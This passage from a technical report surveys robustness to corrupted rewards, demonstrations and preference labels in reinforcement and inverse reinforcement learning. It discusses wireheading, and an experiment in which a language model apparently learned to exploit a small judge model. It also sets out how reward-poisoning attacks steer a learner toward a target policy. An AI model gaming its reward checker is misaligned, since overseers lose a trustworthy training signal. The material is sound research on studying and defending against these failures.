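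An example with three outcomes shows what goes wrong without the union. The robot sees its owner choose A over B in the kitchen, B over C in the hallway and C over A in the bathroom. If it takes all three choices as true, A must be worth at least as much as B, B at least as much as C, and C at least as much as A. Only reward functions that give all three the same value remain in the feasible set, so the robot may choose any outcome. An empty set would have shown that something was false.

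With q = 1, the robot drops each choice in turn and gets three possible rankings:

| Dropped choice | Ranking that remains |
|---|---|
| A over B, in the kitchen | B, then C, then A |
| B over C, in the hallway | C, then A, then B |
| C over A, in the bathroom | A, then B, then C |

It no longer knows which outcome is best, but if only one choice was false, the true ranking is among the three.

The union is harder to compute with than the intersection. For many kinds of feedback, the intersection is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of any two of its members, and standard optimisation methods work well on convex sets. The union is usually not convex. It can also have many parts, from 190 for 20 demonstrations and q = 2 to about 75 million for 100 demonstrations and q = 5.

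### Five choices between two outcomes

Suppose the owner chooses between A and B in five rooms, and the robot may misread the choice in at most two of them (q = 2). If the robot sees three choices of A and two of B, then A is worth at least as much as B, because B could be better only if the robot had misread all three choices of A. One outcome always gets at least three of the five choices, so the robot can always tell which of the two is at least as good as the other.

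| Rooms | Observed choices | What follows for q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 to 0, 4 to 1 or 3 to 2 | The more frequent choice is at least as good |
| 4 | 4 to 0 or 3 to 1 | The more frequent choice is at least as good |
| 4 | 2 to 2 | Nothing |

In the last row, dropping the two choices of A leaves the reward functions that favour B, and dropping the two choices of B leaves those that favour A. The union of these two sets contains every reward function. The threshold of more than 2q choices is the same as for a majority vote on a state's reward.

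But five choices of A over B establish only that A is worth more. They remove the uncertainty about corruption from that comparison, but not the ambiguity about how much more A is worth, which would exist even if no room were corrupt. To be sure of learning whether A is worth twice as much as B, the robot also has to see the choice involving a coin toss in five rooms. These can be the same five rooms, because a corrupt room counts only once toward q.

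### Experts with unlimited errors

Without a limit on errors, even complete knowledge of an expert's behaviour reveals nothing about the expert's reward. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this by describing an expert with two parts, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner stands for everything about how the expert turns goals into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy,

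π = p(R).

For any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that produces π from that reward function. The simplest example is a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. So a person who plays chess badly might want to win but lack skill, might be losing on purpose, or might have no preference about the game.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not help the observer, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be. In one, the expert has no preferences and follows π by rote. In another, the expert is perfectly rational and wants exactly what it does. In a third, the expert wants the opposite and always picks the worst action. An accurate account of a human's preferences and biases is likely to be more complicated than all three.

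The third explanation uses the same logic as the mirror argument behind the no-free-lunch theorem. Take any explanation (p, R) and define a reversed planner by p⁻(X) = p(−X). Then

p⁻(−R) = p(R) = π,

so an expert with the opposite goals and the reversed planner behaves identically. The two reversals cancel, with the planner in the place of the corruption function. The reversed explanation is also almost as simple as the original, since it only adds two minus signs. The same is true of a mirrored corruption function, so a preference for simple corruption functions would not defeat the mirror argument either (this last inference is the report's own).

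The mirror argument gives a lower bound on the regret of an agent that has to act, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer cannot infer the reward, even from a complete record of the expert's policy.

A limit on errors also breaks the symmetry here. An owner who always picks the worse outcome makes a false choice in all five rooms, so a limit of q = 2 rules out this explanation (again, this is the report's own inference). But no observed behaviour could confirm the limit itself. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the expert that observation alone cannot provide, and a value for q is one such assumption.

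### A misread action in cooperative IRL

The agent may also misread the actions of an expert who acts perfectly. Everitt and colleagues constructed an example for cooperative IRL, where the agent and the human share a goal that only the human knows.

There are two states. The agent can go to state 1 or state 2 with certainty, whatever the human does, or it can wait. The human's action matters only if the agent waits. The human can then pull toward state 1 or toward state 2, and pulling toward state 1 is more likely to lead there. The agent doesn't know the exact probabilities. Whenever it waits in state 2, it sees the human pull toward state 2, and half the time they end up in state 1 anyway. Two hypotheses explain this:

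| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State the human prefers | State 1 | State 2 |
| Is state 2 corrupt? | Yes | No |
| What the human really does in state 2 | Pulls toward state 1 | Pulls toward state 2 |
| What the agent sees | A pull toward state 2 | A pull toward state 2 |
| Chance of moving to state 1 | 50% | 50% |

Waiting in state 1 does not help, because the human cannot influence what happens there and so cannot show a preference. All the evidence about which state is better comes from state 2, which may be corrupt. If the agent considers corruption less likely than correct perception, it concludes that the human prefers state 2 and stays there. Under hypothesis 1, the agent then incurs the maximum regret.

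This example depends on a coincidence, whereas the short-circuited shower needed only one false reading (this analysis is the report's own). The two hypotheses look the same only because the agent is uncertain about both the transitions and its own perception, and the numbers happen to match. If the agent knew how the human's actions affect the next state, it could use the 50 percent to work out what the human really did, since a pull toward state 1 succeeds more often than a pull toward state 2 fails.

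Everitt and colleagues constructed the example in response to a dispute among AI safety researchers that they knew from informal discussions at conferences. Some researchers argued that cooperative IRL agents are immune to reward corruption because they use what they observe only as evidence about a true signal, and so have no incentive to corrupt that evidence. Others argued that these agents are just as vulnerable as RL agents because they too observe only a function of the reward, in their case the human's best action or policy.

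The agent in the example was deceived even though it had no incentive to be, so the argument for immunity is right about incentives but does not show that the agent is immune. The CR agent, which also treats rewards only as evidence, could lose almost all the available reward in the same way. Everitt and colleagues add that a highly intelligent cooperative IRL agent may be prone to wireheading, because it may find a corrupt state in which all the evidence suggests that the state is very good.

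The claim of equal vulnerability is also too strong. A human's choice often contains information about several states, and more may have to go wrong to produce a clear false preference than to make a sensor stick. Everitt and colleagues concede in a footnote that cooperative IRL agents may be less vulnerable for this reason. Their learnability theorem depends only on the observers of each state and the corruption limit, not on the agent's motives.

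### Estimating which actions to trust

A learner that knows how often its sensors err can account for random errors with standard statistics. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, Shahryari and Doshi (2017) describe a learner robot that wants to slip past a patrolling robot it can usually only hear. The learner's observation model gives the probability of each sound for every state and action of the patroller. The learner alternates between estimating the patroller's likely paths from the sounds and estimating the reward function that would explain those paths. The agent in the cooperative IRL example has no such model, because it still needs to find out whether it misreads actions in state 2.

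*Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014) presents an earlier method, which uses the demonstrations themselves to estimate which ones to distrust. The motivating example is taxi routes. Most drivers take efficient routes, but a few are new to the job and some make detours on purpose to earn more. Zheng and colleagues call such errors sparse, meaning that most demonstrations are nearly optimal and a few may be badly wrong.

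Their starting point is a common model of a slightly imperfect expert. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the expert can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The probability that the expert takes action a is

P(a | s) = exp(α · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(α · Q(s, a′)), summed over all actions a′.

Earlier Bayesian IRL used one known value of the reliability parameter α for all actions. Zheng and colleagues give each observed action its own unknown α between 0 and 1. An action with α = 1 is strong evidence about the reward. If α = 0, all actions are equally likely, so the observed one doesn't affect the estimated reward.

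A two-action example, with numbers chosen for this report, shows when the method discounts a demonstration. If the observed action is worse than the alternative by 1, a reliable expert still takes it 27 percent of the time and an unreliable one 50 percent, so the action is only weak evidence of unreliability. If it is worse by 5, the probabilities are 0.7 percent and 50 percent, so an unreliable expert is about 75 times as likely to take it.

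Without further assumptions, the learner could dismiss every action that doesn't fit its reward estimate. Zheng and colleagues therefore write an action's reliability α as exp(−γ²) and give γ a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. This prior favors treating most actions as fully reliable but lets the learner treat a few as almost worthless with only a small penalty. A Gaussian prior has thinner tails, so bad demonstrations would keep some of their influence.

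The algorithm then repeats two steps until the results stop changing:

1. Given the current reward function, estimate the reliability of every action.
2. Given those reliabilities, estimate the reward function again, with little weight on unreliable actions.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on simulated grids, assigning one reliability α to each trajectory instead of one to each action. They made 10 percent of the trajectories nearly random, with an average α of 0.1, and gave the others an average α of 0.9. The method recovered the rewards more accurately than both ordinary Bayesian IRL and a version with a Gaussian prior, and it was better at recognising the bad trajectories.

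They also applied it to more than 3,000 taxi trips in part of Shenzhen with about 500 road segments. Ten percent of the training trips either had no passengers, when drivers have other aims, or were trips that people had labelled as obvious detours. The true cost of each road is unknown, so the researchers measured how well each method predicted drivers' decisions on new trips with passengers. For most of these trips, the new method gave the drivers' actual decisions an average probability of about 96 percent (converted from the paper's logarithmic scale), and the other two methods did clearly worse.

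These results are evidence about scattered errors. No theorem limits the damage from a given number of false demonstrations, and the algorithm evaluates each action using a reward function estimated from the same actions. If most drivers at the airport take the same detour, the algorithm may rate the detour as a good road and the honest drivers as unreliable (this example is the report's own). Honest behaviour elsewhere in the city would not necessarily correct this, since trips elsewhere may never use those roads. A sparse prior also makes a large number of errors unlikely but still possible, whereas q is a strict limit on the number of corrupt states.

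### Imitation with a median

*Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* requires errors to look unusual, whereas *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) allows arbitrary errors. An adversary may choose any fraction ε < 1/2 of the demonstrated state-action pairs and replace them with anything. However, the method learns only a policy and not a reward function, so it can copy the expert but cannot work out what the expert would want in an environment with different transitions.

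The usual way to copy an expert is behaviour cloning, which chooses the policy that makes the demonstrated actions most probable. It minimises the average of the loss −log π(a | s) over the demonstrated pairs (s, a). One extreme value can move an average by any amount, so an adversary can easily corrupt it.

Liu and colleagues replace the average with a median of means. They randomly divide the N samples into batches of at most 1/(3ε) samples, average the loss in each batch, and take the median of these averages. A false sample can affect only its own batch. There are at least 3εN batches and only εN false samples, so at least two thirds of the batches are clean. The affected batches are therefore always a minority, just as q corrupt observers are when there are q + 1 honest ones.

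With 60,000 samples and 10 percent corruption, for example, a batch can hold three samples. That makes 20,000 batches, at most 6,000 of which contain a false sample. At 20 percent corruption, a batch can hold only one sample. Above one third, even a batch of one is too large, so the method's condition on batch size excludes corruption rates between one third and one half, which the definition of corruption allows. These calculations are this report's own.

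The full method compares two policies. It looks for

min over π of max over π′ of median over batches j of (ℓ_j(π) − ℓ_j(π′)),

where ℓ_j is the average loss in batch j. The policy π′ is a challenger that tries to explain the typical batch better than π does. The expert's own policy is one possible challenger, so π can only do well if it explains the typical batch about as well as the expert's policy. In practice, the algorithm finds the batch with the median difference, adjusts both policies to improve on that batch, and then divides the samples again.

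Liu and colleagues state a guarantee for the case where the expert's policy belongs to a known finite set Π. With high probability, the average squared distance between the learned policy and the expert's is at most of the order of

log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ,

where δ is the permitted probability of failure and τ is the final value of the quantity that the method minimises. The first term shrinks as the number of samples grows. The second contains a part proportional to ε, which does not.

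No method could remove that part entirely (this argument is the report's own). Suppose the expert spends a share ε of its time in the bathroom, and the adversary replaces every action there with its opposite. The samples are then the same as those from an expert who really acts that way in the bathroom, so no learner can tell which expert to copy. A corrupt state has the same effect if the agent misreads every action in it. False samples may be a small share of the total, but every sample from that state is false, so the learner can't find the true actions by taking the majority.

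The loss in reward can be much larger than ε suggests, because a single wrong action can take the learner to situations that the expert never demonstrated. With a discount factor of γ, the bound on the loss is of the order of

√(log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ) / (1 − γ)².

In this report's own example, γ = 0.9 and rewards are between 0 and 1, so the total discounted reward is at most 10. At 1 percent corruption, and ignoring constants, the part of the bound that remains with unlimited data is √0.01 / 0.01 = 10, so the bound doesn't rule out losing all of the reward. To guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of the maximum, corruption would have to be below about 0.01 percent.

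The proof also appears to have a weak point. It derives an error rate for all N samples from a batch that may contain only a few of them, and in doing so equates the average of a power with the power of the average, which is not valid in general. The experiments therefore support the method better than the theorem does.

Liu and colleagues tested a robust version of behaviour cloning on four simulated walking and running robots, with up to 20 percent of the 60,000 demonstrated samples corrupted. The false actions were either extreme values or random ones. Ordinary behaviour cloning failed badly, while the robust version obtained nearly as much reward as the expert at every level of corruption. It also beat an earlier method that repeatedly gives less weight to actions that are improbable under its current policy. Such a method can make the results worse if it gives the false samples too much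 weight at the start. The algorithm for taxi routes has the same risk. The robust version took between 2.4 and 4.2 times as long to train as ordinary cloning on clean data.

These tests corrupted randomly chosen samples, so a large majority of the samples in every kind of situation were still intact. An adversary could probably do more harm by replacing all the actions in one important situation, such as the moment before the robot loses its balance.

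### Choosing against the worst reward that fits

The work on feasible sets takes up the other source of ambiguity. Most IRL algorithms pick one reward function from the feasible set and proceed as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli instead recommend the decision x whose loss is smallest under the least favourable reward function that still fits:

min over x of max over r in R of L(r, x).

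Here L(r, x) is the loss from decision x if r is the true reward function. Designers can also use the resulting value, the worst-case loss, to judge whether they need more feedback before relying on the decision. Planning for at most D deviating states follows the same principle, but the set of possible rewards comes from the limit on deviations instead of from demonstrations.

The Rob-ReL algorithm handles one kind of decision, estimating how much better one policy is than another. It finds the smallest difference m and the largest difference M across all feasible reward functions, and returns the midpoint (M + m)/2. The estimate can be wrong by at most (M − m)/2.

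In one small experiment, a simulated person named Alice drives along a three-lane road and values three kinds of objects at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm had to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The correct answer was 0.39. It had six pieces of feedback, all consistent with her true values. The feasible differences ranged from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback was not enough to determine which policy Alice preferred. The algorithm returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a possible error of up to 0.82. An algorithm that picked an arbitrary feasible reward function could have been wrong by up to 1.64.

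This approach does not handle adversarial corruption, because its guarantee requires every piece of feedback to be true of the target reward. It does allow for an expert whose return is below the best possible by up to a known amount t. That is a limit on the size of an error, like the one Everitt and colleagues rejected for rewards.

One could extend Rob-ReL to q false pieces of feedback by using the union (this extension is the report's own). The algorithm would run once for each way of dropping q pieces, then return the midpoint between the smallest m and the largest M across all runs. For Alice, this would take six runs at q = 1 and 15 at q = 2. The possible error could not fall below 0.82, since dropping feedback never narrows the range. Each run would need some reward function that satisfies the remaining feedback by some margin, a condition Lazzati and Metelli assume in their proof.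 The contradictory choices among A, B and C violate this condition, so a violation can be a sign that some feedback is false.

### Several experts, none of them optimal

Demonstrators who are merely imperfect can still reveal a lot if the learner knows how imperfect they are. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, study a learner that observes several demonstrators and is given a limit εₖ on how much return each one loses compared with the best policy. The learner keeps the reward functions under which no demonstrator exceeds its limit.

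Their measure of success is the largest loss that the truly optimal behaviour would appear to have under any reward function that remains. They prove that this is at most the smallest value of

(distance from optimal behaviour) + ε

over all the demonstrators and all mixtures of them. Behaviour here means the share of time spent on each combination of state and action, with later steps counting less. If one demonstrator is good in the kitchen and another in the garden, an average of the two may be closer to optimal than either.

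A second theorem holds even if no demonstrator or mixture of demonstrators is close to optimal. It applies if the declared limits are tight and the demonstrators behave differently enough. Every badly wrong reward function is then excluded because it makes at least one demonstrator look worse than declared. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which their first bound is arbitrarily small but the error of two standard methods, one based on maximum entropy and one on rankings of demonstrators, stays fixed.

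Kim and colleagues assume, however, that no declared limit excludes a reward function they want to recover. If a demonstrator is worse than declared, the true reward may drop out of the feasible set, and further demonstrators cannot bring it back because each can only shrink the set. Rewards in their model add up to 1 over all combinations of states and actions, so giving a demonstrator a limit of 1 imposes no restriction and amounts to ignoring it. Designers who know which demonstrator is corrupt can therefore exclude it within the existing theory. If they know only that at most q are corrupt, they would again need a union, here of the feasible sets left after dropping each possible group of q demonstrators (both inferences are this report's own).

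## Limits on corrupted time steps, samples and labels

Most research on learning from corrupted rewards limits the number of corrupted episodes, the share of corrupted samples or the number of false labels, rather than the number of corrupt states. These limits suit sensors that fail, or attackers who can interfere, only occasionally. They allow much stronger guarantees than a limit on states, mainly because an agent that keeps returning to a state can expect to get an uncorrupted reading there eventually.

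Suppose the kitchen's true reward is 0.8, but its sensor shows 0 on a random tenth of the robot's visits. After 11 visits, the median reading is 0.8 unless at least six readings were false, and the chance of that is about 0.03 percent. The shower's short-circuited sensor always shows 1, so its median reading is 1 after any number of visits. The house examples in this section are this report's own.

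### A budget over episodes

*Corruption Robust Exploration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that repeats a task of fixed length. Each repetition is called an episode. An adversary may change both the rewards and the transition probabilities in C episodes, choosing which ones as learning proceeds. The agent does not know C.

Standard algorithms handle this badly because they are optimistic, meaning they always take the action with the highest plausible value. The adversary can make the best action look poor in the first few episodes. The agent then prefers other actions and never collects the data that would correct its mistake.

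The algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues runs several learners, called layers, side by side and uses the more robust layers less often. If C, the number of corrupted episodes, is 100 and the agent uses one layer in 1 of every 128 episodes, that layer gets less than one corrupted episode on average (the numbers are this report's own). It learns slowly, but its data are almost clean. When it rules out an action as inferior, the faster layers must drop that action too.

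For a task of fixed size, this gives a regret of the order of C·√T + C², where T is the number of episodes. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, improve it to

√T + C,

again without the agent knowing C. If the best policy beats the second best by Δ, then 1/Δ replaces √T whenever it is smaller. The difference between the two bounds is large. For a million episodes with a reward between 0 and 1 in each, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this report's own calculation gives:

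| Corrupted episodes | C·√T + C² | √T + C |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | More than the largest possible loss | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | More than the largest possible loss | 11,000 |

Wei and colleagues also run several learners at once, each designed for a different guess of C. A higher guess lets a learner tolerate more corruption but makes it learn more slowly. Each learner's regret has a proven limit if its guess is high enough. If one learner does worse than another by more than this limit allows, its guess must have been too low, and the algorithm can stop relying on it.

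Lykouris and colleagues point out that a loss proportional to C is unavoidable, and √T + C matches a known lower bound. An example of this report's own shows why the loss must grow with C. One of two rooms is worth 1 and the other 0, but for the first C days the adversary makes both show 0. The robot cannot tell the rooms apart during those days, so for at least one of the two possible arrangements it spends, on average, at least half of them in the wrong room and loses at least C/2.

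Other researchers study an adversary that may choose new rewards in every episode, and they usually measure regret in the rewards it chose. Wei and colleagues note that if the transitions stay fixed, the agent can still have almost as little regret as with fixed rewards. But a robot that spends all its time in the short-circuited shower has no regret by this measure. If the adversary can also choose the transitions freely in every episode, low regret is impossible even by this measure.

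### A random share of the samples

In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, chance decides at each step whether the adversary may interfere. With a probability ε below one half, the adversary replaces the reward with any number, however large, and may use the whole history to choose it. The agent's aim is to estimate the optimal value of every action in every state. After T steps, its largest error is of the order of

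1/√T + √ε,

leaving out factors that depend on the task. The second term never disappears. The paper proves that an error of the order of σ·√ε/(1 − γ) is unavoidable in the worst case, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the true rewards and γ is the discount factor. Noise gives the adversary cover, because a moderately false reward can pass for an unusual true one. With γ = 0.9 and 1 percent of the rewards corrupted, and ignoring constants, the unavoidable error equals one standard deviation of the noise (this report's own calculation).

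The algorithm keeps a list of the rewards it has received for each state and action. It uses half of each list to set an upper and a lower cutoff, then averages the values in the other half that fall between those cutoffs. If this average is implausibly large, it uses 0 instead. The designers have to supply an upper bound on ε.

This method's guarantee gets worse if the agent rarely tries some action in some state. In a grid with 25 states and five actions, each of the 125 combinations takes up 0.8 percent of the steps if the agent tries them equally often, which multiplies the corruption term by 125. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, remove this factor and match the lower bound. Their agent collects a large batch of data before each update of its value table, which makes each update much less noisy. With γ = 0.9 and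 a billion steps, it would update the table only about 415 times (this report's calculation from their formula).

Their adversary may also falsify the agent's observation of where an action led, with its own probability ε′. The error that remains is then of the order of the larger of

√ε/(1 − γ) and ε′/(1 − γ)²,

apart from factors for the size and noise of the rewards. This solves part of the problem that Everitt and colleagues left open, of an agent that may be wrong about its location. But the agent of Maity and Mitra still knows its current state correctly when it chooses an action, and false reports of the next state come at random moments. A robot whose location sensor always mistakes the shower for the hallway is outside their model.

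Maity and Mitra stress that the adversary chooses what to inject but not when. The following example, which is this report's own, shows why this restriction matters so much. If the adversary could choose which 1 percent of the steps to corrupt, it could falsify every reward for one of the grid's 125 combinations without reaching that limit. The agent would then receive the same false reward on every visit, as in a permanently corrupt state, and neither cutoffs nor a median could help. Corrupted demonstrations cause the same problem when the adversary can choose to replace all those from one room.

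### Flipped preference labels

Developers often train language models on people's judgments of which of two outputs is better. In Ni and Lai (2026), *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, the agent gets one label after each of K episodes and no numerical rewards. The label compares what the agent just did with a fixed reference. An adversary sees each uncorrupted label before deciding whether to flip it, and can flip at most C labels in total. The agent knows an upper bound on C. It also knows d features whose weighted sum is the true reward, but has to learn the weights.

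Ni and Lai consider an agent that cares about bad outcomes, so it maximises the average return over the worst share α of its episodes. If it knows the transitions, its regret is at most of the order of

(d/κ)·√(K/α) + d·C/(κ·α),

where κ measures how strongly the labels respond to differences in reward. With α = 0.2, focusing on the worst outcomes multiplies the clean part of the bound by about 2.2 and the corrupted part by 5. A few flips about rare disasters can change which outcomes the agent considers worst. The penalty for corruption again grows in proportion to C, and the argument with two rooms suggests that no method can avoid this, because an adversary that fixes the first C labels leaves the agent nothing to learn from them.

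The algorithm limits how much any one label can change its estimate. A flipped label distorts the estimate most when the comparison involves a combination of features the agent is very uncertain about, so the agent gives such comparisons less weight. It must set the weight before it observes the label. If no label can shift the estimate by more than χ, measured in units of the agent's uncertainty, then C flipped labels can shift it by at most χ·C. The agent widens its margin of error by that amount.

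Ni and Lai tested this in a very small simulated task with 20 flips in 6,000 comparisons. Across four kinds of attack, the average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version that allowed for flips but gave all comparisons equal weight. A method that ignored corruption sometimes had even lower regret. But with 80 flips, the true reward fell outside that method's margin of error in all ten trials.

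The agent never asks about the same episode twice, so it cannot detect a flipped label by repeating the question. But two episodes with similar features must have similar rewards, so it can check each label against many others. The distance rule similarly made neighbouring states approximate observers of one another (this comparison is the report's own). If people consistently misjudge some feature, however, every comparison that involves it may be false, and C grows with the number of episodes.

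### What one corrupt state does to a budget

The same growth makes guarantees of this kind useless against a permanently corrupt state. The derivation is this report's own. Suppose a single state shows a reward that is too high by e, and that the agent spends a share ρ of its time there. After T steps, the false rewards it has received add up to

C = ρ·e·T.

If the regret bound is √T + C, then the bound per step is

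1/√T + ρ·e.

Only the first term goes to zero over time. For a robot that stays in the shower, ρ and e are both 1, so the bound is at least the largest possible loss, even without the constants. The learners that Wei and colleagues use for tasks of this kind have bounds that multiply C by the number of states times the number of actions, among other factors. With 25 states and five actions, the bound guarantees nothing once ρ·e reaches 0.8 percent.

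Wei and colleagues count C more strictly. For each episode, they take the largest change at any state and action, whether or not the agent goes there. The corrupt shower therefore uses up some of the budget in every episode, even if the robot never enters the bathroom.

The robot in the shower really does lose reward at every step, so a cleverer proof would not help. The algorithm's own check also fails because it compares learners by the rewards they observe, and a learner that has found the shower appears to be the best.

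The models with a random share of corrupted samples require ε to be below one half. They therefore exclude a corrupt state that always shows a false reward, because every sample from that state is false.

Conversely, if each of 25 rooms shows one false reward and only true rewards after that, C is at most 25, which is negligible over a million episodes. But a designer who counted every room that had ever shown a false reward would have to set q to 25, and would then have no guarantee. A limit on corrupt states and a limit on corrupted time steps therefore protect against different things, and neither implies the other.

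An agent can face both random glitches and permanently corrupt states. If the true rewards contain no noise and glitches affect fewer than half of its visits to each state, it can take the median reading for each state. This removes the glitches and leaves one fixed observed reward per state, at most q of which are permanently false. The agent can then choose at random among the states with high medians or, if it has decoupled feedback, take the medians of the individual reports and hold a majority vote (again the report's own suggestion).

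### Poisoning rewards cheaply

Counting only the false rewards that the agent receives does not make the budget work for permanently corrupt states, even though a rarely visited one would use little of it. Suppose the kitchen is truly worth 0.8 but always shows 0, while the hallway correctly shows 0.1. A robot that tries the kitchen ten times and then settles in the hallway has received only 8 units of false reward, but it loses 0.7 at every later step. To protect itself, it would have to return to the kitchen more times than the adversary can falsify the reward, which is impossible because a permanently corrupt kitchen shows a false reward on every visit.

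*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies an adversary who wants the agent to follow a particular target policy. The adversary sees each state, action and reward, and may change the reward before the agent receives it. An environment is attackable if, for any learner whose regret per episode tends to zero, some attack makes the learner follow the target policy in almost all episodes while the total change to the rewards, averaged over episodes, also tends to zero.

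The attack leaves the rewards along the target policy alone and lowers the reward of any deviation from it. A good learner soon stops deviating, after which the adversary has to corrupt almost no rewards. The attack therefore needs less total corruption when the agent learns more efficiently.

This is consistent with the √T + C guarantee because the two results measure corruption differently (this explanation is the report's own). Here, corruption counts only when the agent deviates. Under the definition of Wei and colleagues, the false penalty for deviating counts in every episode, so C grows in proportion to T and their bound guarantees nothing. The poisoned rewards also stay the same across episodes, so in effect the adversary has made the environment permanently corrupt.

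Some environments resist such an attack. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove this for linear MDPs, in which both rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a list of features. To find out whether an attack can work, one looks for new reward weights that meet three conditions:

- The target action is better than every alternative by at least ε* in all states that the target policy visits.
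- The rewards of the target actions do not change.
- The new weights stay within a fixed size limit.

An optimisation program finds the largest margin between actions, ε*, which is unrelated to the share of corrupted samples. The environment is attackable exactly when ε* is above zero. Otherwise, any successful attack needs an amount of corruption that grows in proportion to the number of episodes, even against a standard learner with no special protection.

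Environments resist attack when actions share features. Suppose an adversary wants the robot to stay in the hallway, worth 0.1, and avoid the kitchen, worth 0.8. If each room has its own feature, the attack works because the adversary can lower the kitchen's reward to 0 without changing the hallway's. Now suppose the only feature is the amount of cleaning done, which is 1 in the kitchen and 1/8 in the hallway, and the reward is that amount times a weight of 0.8. Keeping the hallway's reward at 0.1 means keeping the weight at 0.8, so the kitchen is still worth 0.8 and the margin ε* is −0.7. Every uncorrupted reward the robot observes in the hallway strengthens its estimate that cleaning is rewarded, so it keeps going back to the kitchen, and the adversary has to keep corrupting rewards.

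Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the program on three nonlinear simulated control tasks. They trained a network to describe each task in features that make it approximately linear, then used the program to predict whether an attack would succeed. They collected 100 learned environments of each kind. When the program classed an environment as attackable, the learner adopted the adversary's policy in 97 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the task. When it classed one as resistant, the attack failed in 88 to 93 percent of cases.

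The same task could be attackable in one training run and resistant in another because the learned features differed. Resistance in these experiments was therefore a property of the learned features, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say it might not hold for the original task. Their proof of resistance also covers only one standard algorithm and a particular class of attacks. Designers can hardly rely on such resistance as a defence yet, but they could use the program to identify environments that are easy to attack.

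### Random and systematic errors in automatic checks

Automatic checks used to train language models can make both random and permanent errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much random error this training can tolerate. They trained Qwen3 8B, a fairly small language model, on 374 short programming problems with three tests each. The model wrote several programs for each problem, each program was rewarded by the share of tests it passed, and training made the better programs more likely. They flipped some test results during training, then evaluated the model on 90 other problems with error-free tests.

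In their main experiment, Plesner and colleagues flipped all the results for a problem at once with probability p. The model scored 0.487 before training and 0.890 after training with correct results. With p up to 20 percent, the average score stayed within one percentage point of 0.890. It was 1.4 points lower at 25 percent and 2.0 points lower at 30 percent, and it fell sharply from 40 percent. These estimates are uncertain. At 20 percent, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues therefore claim no general threshold below which errors are harmless.

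The mathematics explains much of this tolerance. The training method compares programs written for the same problem. Let A be the list of adjustments that the correct results would produce. If all the results are flipped, the adjustments become −A, so on average they are

(1 − p)·A + p·(−A) = (1 − 2p)·A.

At 20 percent corruption, the average adjustment is 60 percent of its normal size and still points in the right direction. At 50 percent, only a small penalty for answers without code remains, because the researchers never corrupted that penalty.

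How the errors are arranged also matters. The table compares several kinds of error, each at a rate of 10 percent, along with two language models that judged the programs by reading them.

| Checker during training | Runs | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct test results | 4 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| All results for a problem flipped together | 6 | 0.891 | 0.883 |
| One test flipped for all programs | 2 | 0.893 | 0.881 |
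| All tests flipped for one program | 2 | 0.864 | 0.863 |
| Each result flipped separately | 2 | 0.854 | 0.852 |
| Judge with 30 billion parameters | 1 | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Judge with 4 billion parameters | 1 | 0.704 | 0.652 |

Errors that affect single programs seem to do more harm, probably because they scramble the ranking within a group. With so few runs, the size of the difference is unclear.

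In all the experiments with flipped results, the researchers drew the errors afresh each time the model met a problem, so the errors resemble those of the kitchen sensor that fails on a tenth of visits. Plesner and colleagues say they did not model persistent blind spots. The following inference about such blind spots is this report's own. If the checker always reversed the results for the same 20 percent of problems, the average adjustment over all problems might at first be the same as with fresh errors. But a model that can tell the problems apart could learn to solve 80 percent of them and fail the rest, and more training would reinforce both behaviors.

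The judges are closer to this case, because their errors depend on what the model writes. When the model trained with the smaller judge, its rewards kept rising while its true score fell. Plesner and colleagues consider this consistent with a model learning to exploit its judge, though they did not identify a specific trick. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, the trick was the word "python". A panel of judges would not help against a trick that works on all of them.

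Permanent errors can be common even in tests that developers take seriously. OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30 percent of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems, are broken. If 30 percent of an environment's states were corrupt, the bound on the quantilising agent's regret would be

1 − (1 − √0.3)² ≈ 0.80

per step, which is almost no guarantee. The comparison is only an illustration of scale, because these are benchmark tasks and not states of a training environment. The bound is also too pessimistic for tests that reject correct programs, since these give a learner no false reward to pursue.
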